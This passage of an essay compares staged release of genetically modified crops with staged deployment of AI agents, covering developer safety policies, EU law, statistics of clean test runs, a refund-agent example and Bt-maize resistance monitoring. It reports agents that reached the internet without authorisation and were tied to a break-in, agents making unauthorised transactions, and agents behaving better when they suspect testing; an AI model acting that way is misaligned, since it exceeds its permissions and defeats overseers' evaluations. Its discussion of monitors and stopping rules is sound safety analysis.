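Critics complain that the steps became routine or that regulators dropped them. The American record partly supports them, because nearly all the field trials approved in 2004 went through notification, and APHIS hadn't read their containment plans. Ecologists had also warned against relying too much on genetic knowledge. *The Planned Introduction of Genetically Engineered Organisms* points out that knowing exactly which gene has changed doesn't ensure that anyone can predict every ecologically important trait. It encourages small field tests where earlier laboratory or greenhouse work justifies them.

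Defenders reply that a well-known crop doesn't need every step. According to the National Research Council, breeders have planted hundreds of millions of new genetic types without an unmanageable problem. USDA wrote in 2026 that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct set of risks from engineered plants. Requiring the full sequence for every slightly altered maize would leave regulators less time for unusual cases.

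I think the defenders are mostly right about maize, because it hardly survives without farmers and its failures outdoors have mostly cost money. Their evidence is weaker for wild or half-wild plants, which make up a small part of the record. It also comes from a period when regulators often didn't know what had escaped. The National Research Council asked for familiarity with the trait and the site as well as the crop. A regulator who follows that advice can let a familiar maize skip a step and still hold back a familiar grass with a new trait that helps it survive in ditches sprayed with herbicide.

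### When a government withdraws consent

A trial can meet every technical condition and still end. Target Malaria, an international research consortium, began working in Burkina Faso in 2012 and released sterile modified mosquitoes there in 2019. On 11 August 2025, with approval from the national regulators, it released a second type in the village of Souroukoudingan. The released males carried no gene drive and produced mostly male offspring, which don't bite.

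A week later the authorities suspended the work and sealed the facilities that held the mosquitoes. On 22 August the government announced that all the project's activities in the country would end and its samples would be destroyed. The mosquitoes had been out for too short a time for the trial to show much, so the government can't have based its decision on the results. Groups in the country had campaigned against the project for years. Target Malaria had sought agreement from the villages where it worked, but that agreement couldn't protect the trial once the national government changed its mind.

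More data wouldn't necessarily have helped, because some objections are about who controls a technology or who should bear its risks. European Union law allows for such objections. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban growing an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without showing that it is unsafe.

India's regulatory committee approved Bt aubergine in October 2009, after field trials in the country. Four months later, after public hearings in several cities, the environment minister imposed a moratorium on the crop. Bangladesh approved the same modified aubergine in 2013, and its farmers began planting it the following year.

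## Deciding when an agent may do more

In most cases an AI developer decides on its own whether to move an agent up a stage, under a policy that it wrote and can rewrite. The largest developers have published such policies, which are fairly clear about when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards but much vaguer about how well an agent must have behaved before it gets more access.

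### From GPT-2 to capability thresholds

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue text convincingly. The company feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It published larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers had already published their own copy of the largest version in August.

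OpenAI learned less from the stages than it might have, because it released a different model at each one. A clean record for the smallest version is weak evidence about a version twelve times its size. OpenAI also couldn't have reversed a stage, since anyone who had downloaded the model could keep it. OpenAI now keeps its strongest models on its own servers, where it can narrow access as well as widen it.

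Current policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one, and it reviews a written safety case before releasing a model that has reached one.

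Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns automated research. The remaining one covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to work alone and deceive. It is the closest to a stage of release because it depends partly on where the system works. A company could cross it by giving an existing agent more access, without training a new model.

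Anthropic has found it hard to say when a model crosses a threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). The July version of Anthropic's policy, the ninth since 2023 and the fifth in 2026, recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety instead of meeting fixed AI Safety Levels. This leaves room for better evidence but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

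Anthropic also declines to promise that it will follow its own recommendations for the industry if its competitors don't. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Seed companies have less of this problem because regulators hold competing companies' trials to the same rules.

### Restricted releases and waiting periods

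On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its GPT-6 Astra model might have reached Critical, the top threshold, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed it. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra took control of a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a file.

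OpenAI released Astra two days later. It had delayed parts of the work for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and it offered the most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers at first, with other defenders to follow. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement gives no refusal rate below which OpenAI would have withheld Astra. Reaching the threshold had obliged OpenAI to add safeguards, and OpenAI then judged whether they were good enough.

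Anthropic had also limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix software flaws. Limiting access in this way does more to prevent misuse than to help predict it. The partners are professionals with reputations to protect, so their good behaviour is little evidence of what the public would do with the same model.

Astra also went through a restricted period inside OpenAI before more staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stopping rule for this kind of internal work. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the responsible teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, before this rule existed and before the Hugging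 Face break-in, on-call staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic has added delays of its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. It also put off training its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's reason, that it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time.

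The pause on general release depends on a loosely defined result, while the 14-day wait depends only on the calendar. The wait therefore helps only if staff use it to look for problems and the problems appear within that time. UK AISI noticed its agents' misconduct within three days, but OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in eight weeks after they first accessed the internet without authorisation. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

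### Permission under European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the rules for GMO trials, though only for some systems. It requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test systems under official supervision, following an agreed plan. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to other people. Singh and colleagues point out that a regulatory sandbox can document a supervised pilot but can't by itself show that a system is safe to deploy.

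A company may also test certain high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, on real people outside a regulatory sandbox. The authority must approve the testing plan, but if it doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This approval resembles a permit for a confined field trial. An agent that books flights probably isn't on the high-risk list, so its first test with real customers wouldn't need this approval.

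The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers the tests developers run before release, and the break-ins of 2026 made this a practical question.

A developer can argue that its model wasn't on the market and that it meant the test to stay closed. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and nobody intended an agent to attack Hugging Face. But an agent inside a real company's servers has left the laboratory, whatever its developer intended. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to address risks that arise from development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Applying the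 Act to such an agent seems closer to the law's purpose, but the definition gives developers a serious argument against it.

GMO law avoids most of this dispute because a developer needs permission for the first outdoor trial, long before any sale. An AI developer can connect an unreleased agent to the open internet without anyone's permission. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act doesn't change that. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but leaves the release decision to them. OpenAI (2026) published such a document in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

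### Published schemes for agents

Reid and colleagues recommend that a company release its agents in four stages: simple simulations, a realistic sandbox, a limited pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. Evidence from each stage should agree with evidence from earlier stages, and the company should investigate any discrepancy before moving on. This criterion is useful partly because it also covers unexpectedly good results. If an agent does far better with real customers than it did in the sandbox, something about the sandbox was wrong. Reid and colleagues also warn that close supervision during a pilot can hide problems that appear once supervision is reduced.

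Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, proposes a process closer to an inspection. The assessor assigns an agent one of five maturity levels on each of 12 points, such as whether it acts under the right person's authority and whether it fails safely. The company then approves, restricts, fixes or rejects the agent, or keeps monitoring it. Above all, Sure wants proof that controls can stop an improper action before it takes effect. For example, a finance agent might prepare a $75,000 payment, but the instruction must not go out until the required approval exists.

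Singh and colleagues treat a claim about deployment as only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. This rule is better than averaging the 12 scores, which could hide one dangerous weakness behind 11 good results. An agent with a million clean sandbox runs but no test on real customers would still have weak support for release to customers.

The evidence for both schemes is thin. Reid and colleagues describe theirs as a toolkit and acknowledge that the field has no mature standards, while Sure relies on reasoning and worked examples. Neither compares companies that followed the scheme with companies that didn't. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares itself with seven earlier surveys and marks none of them as focusing on release decisions. Anthropic's office shop somewhat supports running a pilot, since a month of trading with real customers exposed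 faults while limiting the losses to one small shop.

### What a clean record proves

A company that moves an agent up a stage usually does so because nothing went badly wrong at the last one. How reassuring that is depends on the number of runs. Suppose the agent fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance that all *n* runs go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

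(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent.

If the next stage has *k* times as many runs, the number of failures to expect there at the upper bound is:

*k* × *n* × (3 ÷ *n*) = 3*k*

Going from 300 runs to 3,000 makes *k* equal to 10, so a perfect record at the first stage is compatible with about 30 failures at the second. That is a limit, and the real number may well be lower:

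| True failure rate | Chance that 300 runs are all clean | Failures expected in 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 3 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 15 |
| 1% | 5% | 30 |

The limit depends only on how many times larger the next stage is than the last. A company that goes from 30,000 runs to 300,000 faces the same limit of 30 failures as one that goes from 300 to 3,000. To bring the limit down to three, it would have to make the next stage no larger than the last. A shop might accept 30 wrong refunds, but a hospital wouldn't accept 30 leaks of medical records. When a single failure would be too many, no practical number of clean runs can justify the next stage, and the company has to restrict what the agent can reach.

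All of this assumes that agents face the same conditions in both stages, but the evidence so far suggests that they often don't. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed chats were off by a median factor of 1.5, but the worst was too low by a factor of about 21. Agents can behave better when they suspect that their conduct is being tested, which makes a clean sandbox record look stronger than it is. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note to the Astra card cautioning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

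Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. If the agent had no failures, the observed rate is zero and multiplying it has no effect, so a tester has to apply the factor to the upper bound instead. A factor of 1.5 raises the 30 possible failures to 45, and a factor of 21 raises them to 630. Nobody can tell beforehand which figure is closer to the truth for a given agent, and such a wide range is a good reason to make the next stage small.

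The runs may not be independent either. If one customer discovers that an agent pays out whenever someone mentions a bereavement, others will soon try it. A hundred failures could then occur close together after thousands of clean runs.

### An illustration: an agent that handles refunds

This example is invented, and its numbers are only illustrative. A shop receives 90,000 refund requests a month, and its staff decide about 2 per cent of them wrongly. The shop wants an agent to take over requests for smaller amounts.

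| Stage | Permissions | Scale | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Handles past requests with a fake payment system | 3,000 requests | Staff decisions on the same requests |
| 2. Shadowing | Reads live requests and drafts decisions, but sends nothing | 3,000 requests | Staff, who decide the same requests without seeing the drafts |
| 3. Approval | Proposes refunds up to $100, and staff approve each one | 3,000 requests | Staff working without the agent |
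| 4. Limited payment | Pays up to $50 on its own, within a daily total | 9,000 requests from randomly chosen customers | Staff, who serve the other customers |
| 5. General use | Pays up to $100 on its own, within a daily total | Up to 90,000 requests a month | A random 2 per cent of requests that staff still decide |

The shop calls two harms serious: an action the agent had no permission to take, and the disclosure of one customer's details to another. It treats ordinary wrong decisions separately, because staff make those too.

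| Stage | Named harms | Criterion for moving up | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Serious harms and wrong decisions | No serious harm, and an error rate less than one percentage point above that of staff | The agent reaches anything outside the simulation |
| 2. Shadowing | Also opening unrelated customers' records | As before, and no unexplained difference from stage 1 | The agent opens one unrelated record |
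| 3. Approval | Also staff approving bad proposals | As before, and staff catch at least 95 per cent of planted errors | One serious harm, or staff miss several planted errors in a day |
| 4. Limited payment | Also customers learning to trick the agent | As before, and no rise in wrong payments from week to week | One serious harm, or spending reaches the daily total |
| 5. General use | Also gradual decline as customers and products change | None, because any new power starts a new sequence | As in stage 4, or an error rate more than one point above that of staff |

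After 3,000 clean requests at stage 3, the upper bound on the rate of serious failures is 0.1 per cent. Stage 4 is three times as large, so it could still produce up to nine serious failures. If each is an unauthorised payment of at most $50, the shop could lose $450. Stage 5 is ten times larger again, and 30 payments of $100 would cost $3,000 in the first month. The shop would survive even if conditions were less favourable and the true figure were several times higher.

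Those sums hold only if the payment system itself rejects anything above the limit. A sentence in the agent's instructions wouldn't be enough. A spending limit also doesn't reduce the harm from a leak of customer details, so the shop should give the agent access only to the orders of the customer it is serving.

The shop needs to compare the agent's ordinary errors with the staff's, as well as count them. If the agent and the staff each handle 3,000 requests, an agent as good as the staff would pass the one-point test nearly nine times in ten, allowing for chance. With a smaller sample, many good agents would fail. At stage 3 the shop has to score the agent's proposals before anyone corrects them, or the agent will get credit for the staff's corrections. The shop also adds some deliberately wrong proposals to check that staff are still reading them, because people who approve requests all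 day may stop.

From stage 4 onwards, the shop can borrow OpenAI's 30-minute rule for doubtful cases. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a flagged payment was harmless, the agent can no longer make payments and goes back to making proposals.

The scheme has a gap between stages 2 and 3. No one can learn how customers will respond to an agent until it sends them something, and dishonest customers have no reason to test it until it controls money. Stage 4 therefore limits payments more tightly than stage 3, even though the agent has passed three stages by then.

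### When a changed agent should go back

A GMO approval covers one fixed event, whereas the shop's agent could change every week. Reid and colleagues argue that rewording an agent's instructions or adding a tool effectively makes it a different agent for testing purposes. Even small changes can matter. In OpenAI's simulated office, adding a few lines on when to ask for approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, and deleting those lines could presumably reverse that reduction.

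How much of the sequence an agent should repeat depends on what has changed. A new underlying model should send the agent back to stage 1, because its behavior may have changed in ways nobody has thought to look for. A new tool with serious consequences, such as the ability to edit customers' bank details, should also send it back to stage 1, even if the model is the same. A rewritten refund policy could send the agent back to stage 2, where the shop can compare its drafts with staff decisions before any customer is affected. After correcting a spelling mistake, the shop should only need to replay a few hundred old requests and check that the answers haven't changed.

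An agent may also need to return to an earlier stage when its surroundings change, even if the agent itself hasn't. If the shop opens in another country, the agent will face different laws and different tricks, so it should return to stage 3 for those customers. Removing a safeguard, such as the daily spending total, also calls for a step back.

Developers face the same question when they build new products on a model they have already released. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, and covered them in an appendix to Astra's system card. An appendix is a reasonable place for this information, but developers can't judge whether a new agent is safe from the model's earlier record alone, because an always-on agent has more time to go wrong than one that answers a single request.

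The main objection to all this retesting is the time and computing power it takes. In the example, stage 4 takes a month if the agent serves a tenth of the customers. OpenAI has released successive models about three months apart, so a shop that adopted each one would spend a third of its time in stage 4 alone. Delay can also make customers less safe, since Astra behaved better than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's tests and a shop still retesting it would be using the older model. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

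The shop can reduce the burden by keeping the approved version in service while the new one moves through the stages. The old version then serves as a second comparator, if its developer keeps it available. The staff should remain the main comparator, though, because small declines from one version to the next could add up, as small differences between successive GMO events could.

Frequent retesting also gives a bad agent more chances to pass by luck. An agent that does serious harm once in 1,000 requests has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 without an incident. If the shop tests 20 such versions and promotes any with a clean record, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The shop should therefore record which versions failed and require a longer clean run from the next one. If it repairs an agent after a serious failure, it shouldn't count the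 clean requests from before the repair, because a different agent handled them.

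## Monitoring GM crops after release

An approved crop stays the same from year to year, but the insects and weeds around it evolve. So some harm can appear only after approval, however good the earlier trials were. Europe requires companies to keep monitoring for such harm, while the United States mostly doesn't.

### Two kinds of monitoring in Europe

Under the European Union's 2001 directive, a company that wants to market a GMO must submit a monitoring plan. *Results from ten years of post-market environmental monitoring* (Bertho, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020), a study mostly by Monsanto staff, describes the plan's two aims as checking on a harm already identified in the risk assessment (case-specific monitoring) and looking for harm that nobody predicted (general surveillance).

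MON 810, Monsanto's caterpillar-killing maize, has the longest record of both case-specific monitoring and general surveillance. European farmers grew about 70,000 hectares of it in 2024, nearly all in Spain. Assessors identified one potential harm from growing it, that the pests could evolve resistance. They identified none from importing it, so regulators required only general surveillance for imports.

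The European Union approved the maize for growing in 1998, before the directive, so Monsanto had to monitor resistance but began general surveillance voluntarily. Monsanto applied to renew the ten-year approval in 2007, and *Assessment of the 2023 post-market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025) still describes that application as pending.

### How a refuge slows resistance

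The maize protects itself against two moths, the European and the Mediterranean corn borer, whose caterpillars tunnel into the stalks. To delay resistance in the moths, breeders make the plant produce a very high dose of the Bt protein, and farmers plant a refuge, a block or strip of ordinary maize nearby. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025) explains the reasoning for the simplest case, in which a single gene controls resistance. Every insect has two copies of the gene, each either resistant (r) or susceptible (s).

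1. At first, r copies are rare, and nearly all of them are in insects that also carry an s copy.
2. The high dose kills these rs insects as well as the ss ones. Only the extremely rare rr insects survive on Bt maize.
3. The refuge produces large numbers of ss moths, so an rr survivor will almost certainly mate with one of them.
4. Their offspring are rs, and Bt maize kills them.

Suppose one gene copy in 1,000 is resistant, and a million caterpillars hatch in Bt maize and 50,000 in the refuge. With a high dose, one moth from the Bt maize joins about 50,000 from the refuge, and the share of resistant copies rises only from 0.100 to 0.102 per cent. If the dose is too low to kill insects with one resistant copy (rs), about 2,000 of them survive too, and the share rises to 2 per cent in one generation. Without a refuge, the high dose would leave only insects with two resistant copies (rr), and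 all their offspring would be resistant.

Cotton pests provide a rough test of the theory, because countries planted very different amounts of refuge.

| Pest and country | Refuges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pink bollworm, United States | Planted for the first ten years | No resistance, and eradicated by 2018 |
| Pink bollworm, India | Scarce | Resistant to two Bt proteins in under ten years |
| Pink bollworm, China | Scarce at first, then more common | Resistance rose, then fell |
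| Two *Helicoverpa* bollworms, Australia | 70 per cent, 1996–2003 | Still susceptible in 2004 |
| *Helicoverpa zea*, United States | At least 4 per cent | Resistant by 2002 |

These countries differ in more than their refuges. The American campaign against pink bollworm also released 11.4 billion sterile moths between 2006 and 2014, which probably did more to eradicate the pest than refuges. The Chinese result is the most persuasive because resistance fell within the same country when refuges became more common. In Australia the dose was too low to meet the standard for those bollworms, so a large refuge may partly make up for a weak dose.

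### Checking refuges and caterpillars in Spain

Spanish farmers with more than 5 hectares of MON 810 must plant a refuge. In Monsanto's 2024 survey of 250 farmers, 196 said they had planted one, 46 were exempt because they grew too little, and eight admitted they hadn't. Monsanto reports 97 per cent compliance, but this includes the exempt farmers. Without them, the figure is 96 per cent. Neighbouring small fields are a more serious concern. Ten neighbours with 4 hectares each grow 40 hectares of Bt maize in total, but each may reasonably think the rule doesn't apply to them. EFSA considers that such clusters need a refuge too, but acknowledges that there is no clear legal framework for a shared one.

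Monsanto's monitoring programme looks for resistance by collecting nearly grown caterpillars each year from ordinary maize in north-eastern Spain, where MON 810 makes up about 60 per cent of the maize crop. Laboratory staff raise them to adulthood, let them mate, and put the newly hatched offspring on food coated with Bt protein. The dose should stop more than 99 per cent of susceptible larvae from moulting within seven days. Staff then move any larva that does moult onto MON 810 leaves to see whether it survives.

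The programme aims to collect 1,000 caterpillars of each species, and to detect resistant gene copies once they make up 3 per cent of the total. In 2024 it found too few European corn borers at 32 of the 36 sites. It collected 458, of which 166 reached adulthood. With a sample that small, the test could reliably detect resistant copies only once they reached 7.8 per cent. Sampling of this species has never met the 3 per cent target since the current method began in 2016.

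The sample of Mediterranean corn borers was much better, with a detection limit of 3.1 per cent, but the results were worse. In all three populations, the dose stopped fewer than 99 per cent of larvae from moulting. In Girona, where farmers had reported unexpected damage to MON 810 in 2021, the figure fell from 95.7 per cent in 2022 to 93.1 per cent in 2023 and 91.8 per cent in 2024.

Two of the 2024 survivors from Girona, both from the same breeding cage, moulted again on Bt leaves. Monsanto suggested that two of the wild insects in that cage had each carried a resistant copy of a gene. Staff bred from the survivors' siblings to check this, but an infection killed the colony.

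Monsanto doesn't regard these results as evidence of resistance. It found no trend across the region between 2016 and 2024, and nearly every larva that hatched on MON 810 leaves died without moulting. EFSA replies that the leaves contain more Bt protein than the stalks where the caterpillars actually feed. It also objects to Monsanto's use of a laboratory strain as the baseline, because Monsanto replaced that strain four times between 2018 and 2022 and has replaced it again since. EFSA concludes that resistance may be evolving in Girona, though nobody has shown that the maize is failing there.

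### The same criticisms, year after year

EFSA reviews Monsanto's report every year, and much of each review repeats the last. *Assessment of the 2017 post-market environmental monitoring report* already noted that the resistance monitoring lacked sensitivity. Messéan and colleagues found that Monsanto's only follow-up in Girona in 2023 was to include it in the routine sampling. They urged the company to define its remedial measures and what would trigger them. A year later EFSA found that the plan still lacked enough detail on both.

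EFSA has long wanted a more sensitive method called an F2 screen. The usual test mainly finds larvae with two copies of the resistance gene (rr), but while resistance is rare, nearly all copies are in insects that carry only one (rs). In this screen, researchers start a separate family from each wild female and mate her offspring with one another. If one of the two founding parents was rs, half of their offspring will carry the r copy, and about one in 16 grandchildren will be rr. A single r copy therefore shows up as a cluster of survivors in one family. Monsanto has agreed to use these screens for the Mediterranean corn borer from 2025, starting in Girona.

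### Resistance around the world

*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (Tabashnik et al., 2023) compiles monitoring data from the first 25 years of Bt crops. It covers 73 cases, each for one pest species, one Bt protein and one country. In 26 cases there was practical resistance, meaning that more than half of the insects in some population were resistant and the crop worked less well in the field. Another 17 were early warnings, in which insects had become genetically less susceptible but the crop still seemed to work. The remaining 30 showed no decrease in susceptibility.

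Early models suggested that pests could become resistant to the crops in as little as three years. Some did within a few years, but many were still susceptible after decades. Cases of practical resistance rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 in 2020. Tabashnik's August 2024 update raised the overall total to 80 cases, 30 of them with practical resistance.

The tally doesn't show how likely pests are to become resistant to a new crop. It includes only monitored pests, and one resistant population is enough to put a whole country in the worst category. The 30 susceptible cases also depend on tests that may be no more sensitive than those used in Spain.

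Crop damage can reveal resistance without routine sampling, as it did with the western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots. In 2009, farmers in Iowa found severe root damage in maize carrying a Bt protein meant to prevent it. Aaron Gassmann and other entomologists at Iowa State University collected beetles from the damaged fields and from fields without such damage, and raised their larvae on the same kind of maize. Larvae from the damaged fields survived significantly better. Farmers had grown maize with that protein in the damaged fields for at least three consecutive years.

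The Iowa investigation was good, but it came late because the failed crop was the first sign of resistance. The main purpose of resistance monitoring, according to *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China*, is to find resistance before the crop fails, while there is still time to limit the damage.

### Looking for the unforeseen

General surveillance of MON 810 has relied mainly on asking farmers. Between 2006 and 2015, interviewers completed 2,627 questionnaires with 1,262 farmers in eight countries. They asked whether each of 25 things, from planting dates to the number of birds, was "as usual" or different compared with ordinary maize. Bertho and colleagues counted a difference as an effect if significantly more than 10 per cent of the answers reported it in the same direction.

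The farmers reported higher yields in 54 per cent of fields and had cut back on insect control in about 20 per cent. No difference in birds, mammals or non-pest insects passed the threshold.

Bertho and colleagues calculated that they needed to survey 2,436 fields to distinguish 10 per cent of farmers from 13 per cent almost every time. They surveyed about 250 a year, so they needed ten years. With one year's answers, the same test would detect that difference only about one time in five. Averaging the answers over ten years could easily have hidden a problem that began in the ninth.

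The published margins of error also look far too small. The range for the share of fields with less insect control is 20.03 to 20.06 per cent, but a sample of 2,627 fields would normally give a range of about 18 to 22 per cent. With wider margins, two of the weaker findings (stronger germination and fewer volunteer plants) would no longer pass the 10 per cent threshold.

The main problem is that the threshold measures how many farmers notice a change, not how large the change is, and surveying more farmers wouldn't fix that. If the number of butterflies fell by a fifth around every field, most farmers probably wouldn't notice. In 2024, 86 per cent of the Spanish farmers who reported high corn borer pressure couldn't distinguish between the two corn borers, the pests they buy the seed to control.

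Other parts of the surveillance have similar gaps. In 2024 Spanish farmers made 436 complaints to seed companies, none of them about how well the Bt trait worked. But the companies ask farmers to report damage that is "higher than expected", which EFSA considers too vague. Monsanto's literature search that year found 455 publications, and the company judged five relevant. The company didn't search for teosinte, a wild relative of maize that now grows as a weed in some Spanish maize fields. EFSA regards the risk from crosses between teosinte and MON 810 as negligible, but a search for unexpected effects ought to include a wild relative that is new to the fields.

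General surveillance has found no unexpected harm in about two decades. This makes large, obvious harm to farms unlikely but provides little evidence about wildlife. Lee, Ardanuy Gabarra and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling and selection of butterfly indicators for general surveillance*, judged that the system had a "very low capacity" to detect environmental harm.

### Counting butterflies instead

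Lang and Bühler (2012), in *Estimation of required sampling effort for monitoring the possible effects*, used Swiss butterfly surveys to estimate how many transects, or fixed walking routes, a monitoring scheme would need. Detecting a 30 per cent change in the total number of butterflies would take 79 transects. Following a single species would take considerably more, because counts of one species vary more from place to place.

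Spain already has butterfly counts suitable for this monitoring. Volunteers and researchers have walked the same routes in Catalonia for years. In *The Catalan butterfly monitoring scheme has the capacity to detect effects*, Lee, Comas i Angelet and colleagues (2020) tested how small a difference these counts could reveal. With 15 years of data, the counts could detect a change of less than 10 per cent in the total number of butterflies. Within a single year, only a few of the measures could detect even a 30 per cent change.

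That study compared areas with more and less intensive farming, not Bt and ordinary maize. Spanish authorities reviewed the country's monitoring networks in 2025 and concluded that none was currently suitable for monitoring MON 810, partly because the networks don't record where farmers grow it. Farmers report those locations to the government each year when they apply for subsidies, but someone would have to combine the two sets of records. Even then, a decline near Bt maize could have other causes, such as a dry year or a new insecticide, so the counts could only show where to investigate.

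EFSA now suggests dropping the questionnaires and relying on a stronger complaint system and literature searches, which is close to what Monsanto proposed in 2020. This would save effort on a method that finds little. But farmers are no more likely to report a decline in butterflies through a complaint system than in an interview.

### Weeds, and the American gap

Weeds can evolve resistance as well. If a farmer sprays glyphosate over a tolerant crop year after year, only the weeds that can withstand it survive. Glyphosate-resistant horseweed had appeared in Delaware soybean fields by 2000. In 2008, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told GAO that widespread use of tolerant crops could make weeds evolve resistance faster.

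The duties to prevent resistance are much weaker for weeds than for insects. EPA treats the protein in a Bt crop as a pesticide, so it can make the company require refuges as a condition of sale. For herbicide-tolerant crops, USDA agreed in 2002 to ask developers for a voluntary plan to manage resistance. It would be hard to persuade farmers to keep refuges for weeds, but they could rotate crops and weedkillers. Weed scientists told GAO that federal support for mapping resistant weeds would help.

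USDA stops monitoring a crop once it deregulates it. GAO found in 2008 that USDA had no systematic programme of oversight after approval, and that EPA relied largely on data from the companies that sell Bt crops. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most food safety, generally didn't monitor approved crops either. Scientists and officials had told GAO that long-term health monitoring was neither necessary nor feasible, because nobody had a hypothesis about what harm to look for and little was known about the long-term effects of ordinary foods.

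GAO therefore recommended that the agencies develop a joint strategy for monitoring only the crops most likely to harm the environment, other farmers or food safety, and for deciding when monitoring could stop. The agencies agreed only in part, and GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

The biotechnology industry thought further monitoring was pointless. Capital Press' *Auditors recommend agencies look into economic impacts* reports that Mike Wach of the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade group, said years of safe cultivation had proved the agencies right. He argued that more monitoring would waste public money and undermine trust in the approval process.

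Wach's argument is reasonable for harms that depend only on the plant, such as a poisonous protein. It doesn't work for resistance, which develops because of how farmers use the crop and which no review before approval could rule out. A lack of reported harm is also weaker evidence when nobody has been assigned to look. In Malheur County, landowners found the modified bentgrass in their ditches.

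### StarLink, approved for animals only

Approval can also depend on conditions that nobody checks. Aventis CropScience's StarLink maize contained a Bt protein that EPA suspected might cause allergies, so in 1998 EPA allowed it in animal feed but not in human food. This relied on farmers, lorry drivers and grain merchants keeping StarLink separate from other yellow maize all the way from the field to the factory.

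In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found traces of StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled more than 300 products. USDA began buying up StarLink maize at a premium of 25 cents a bushel, with Aventis repaying the cost. FDA issued guidance on how to test for StarLink.

GAO cites one estimate that maize producers lost between $26 million and $288 million in revenue in a year. The same study put the indirect cost to the government, through farm support payments, at $172 million to $776 million. StarLink may not have been the only cause of the industry's troubles that year. USDA said good weather may have helped lower maize prices, and that unexpectedly large production and exports from Argentina and Brazil explained part of a drop in American exports. Government doctors examined people who reported allergic reactions but couldn't confirm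 that StarLink had caused any of the reactions. USDA's tests in 2006 and 2007 found no trace of the StarLink protein.

### What made monitoring work

Monitoring worked best when someone had identified the harm beforehand. Before farmers planted the first Bt crops, entomologists expected insects to develop resistance, so they knew which ones to collect and could measure their baseline susceptibility to the Bt toxin. Spanish monitoring began in 1998, the year of approval, and *Sixteen Years of Bt Maize in the EU Hotspot* used that baseline to show that the Mediterranean corn borer had not become less susceptible after 16 years. No one took a comparable baseline for butterflies around MON 810 fields.

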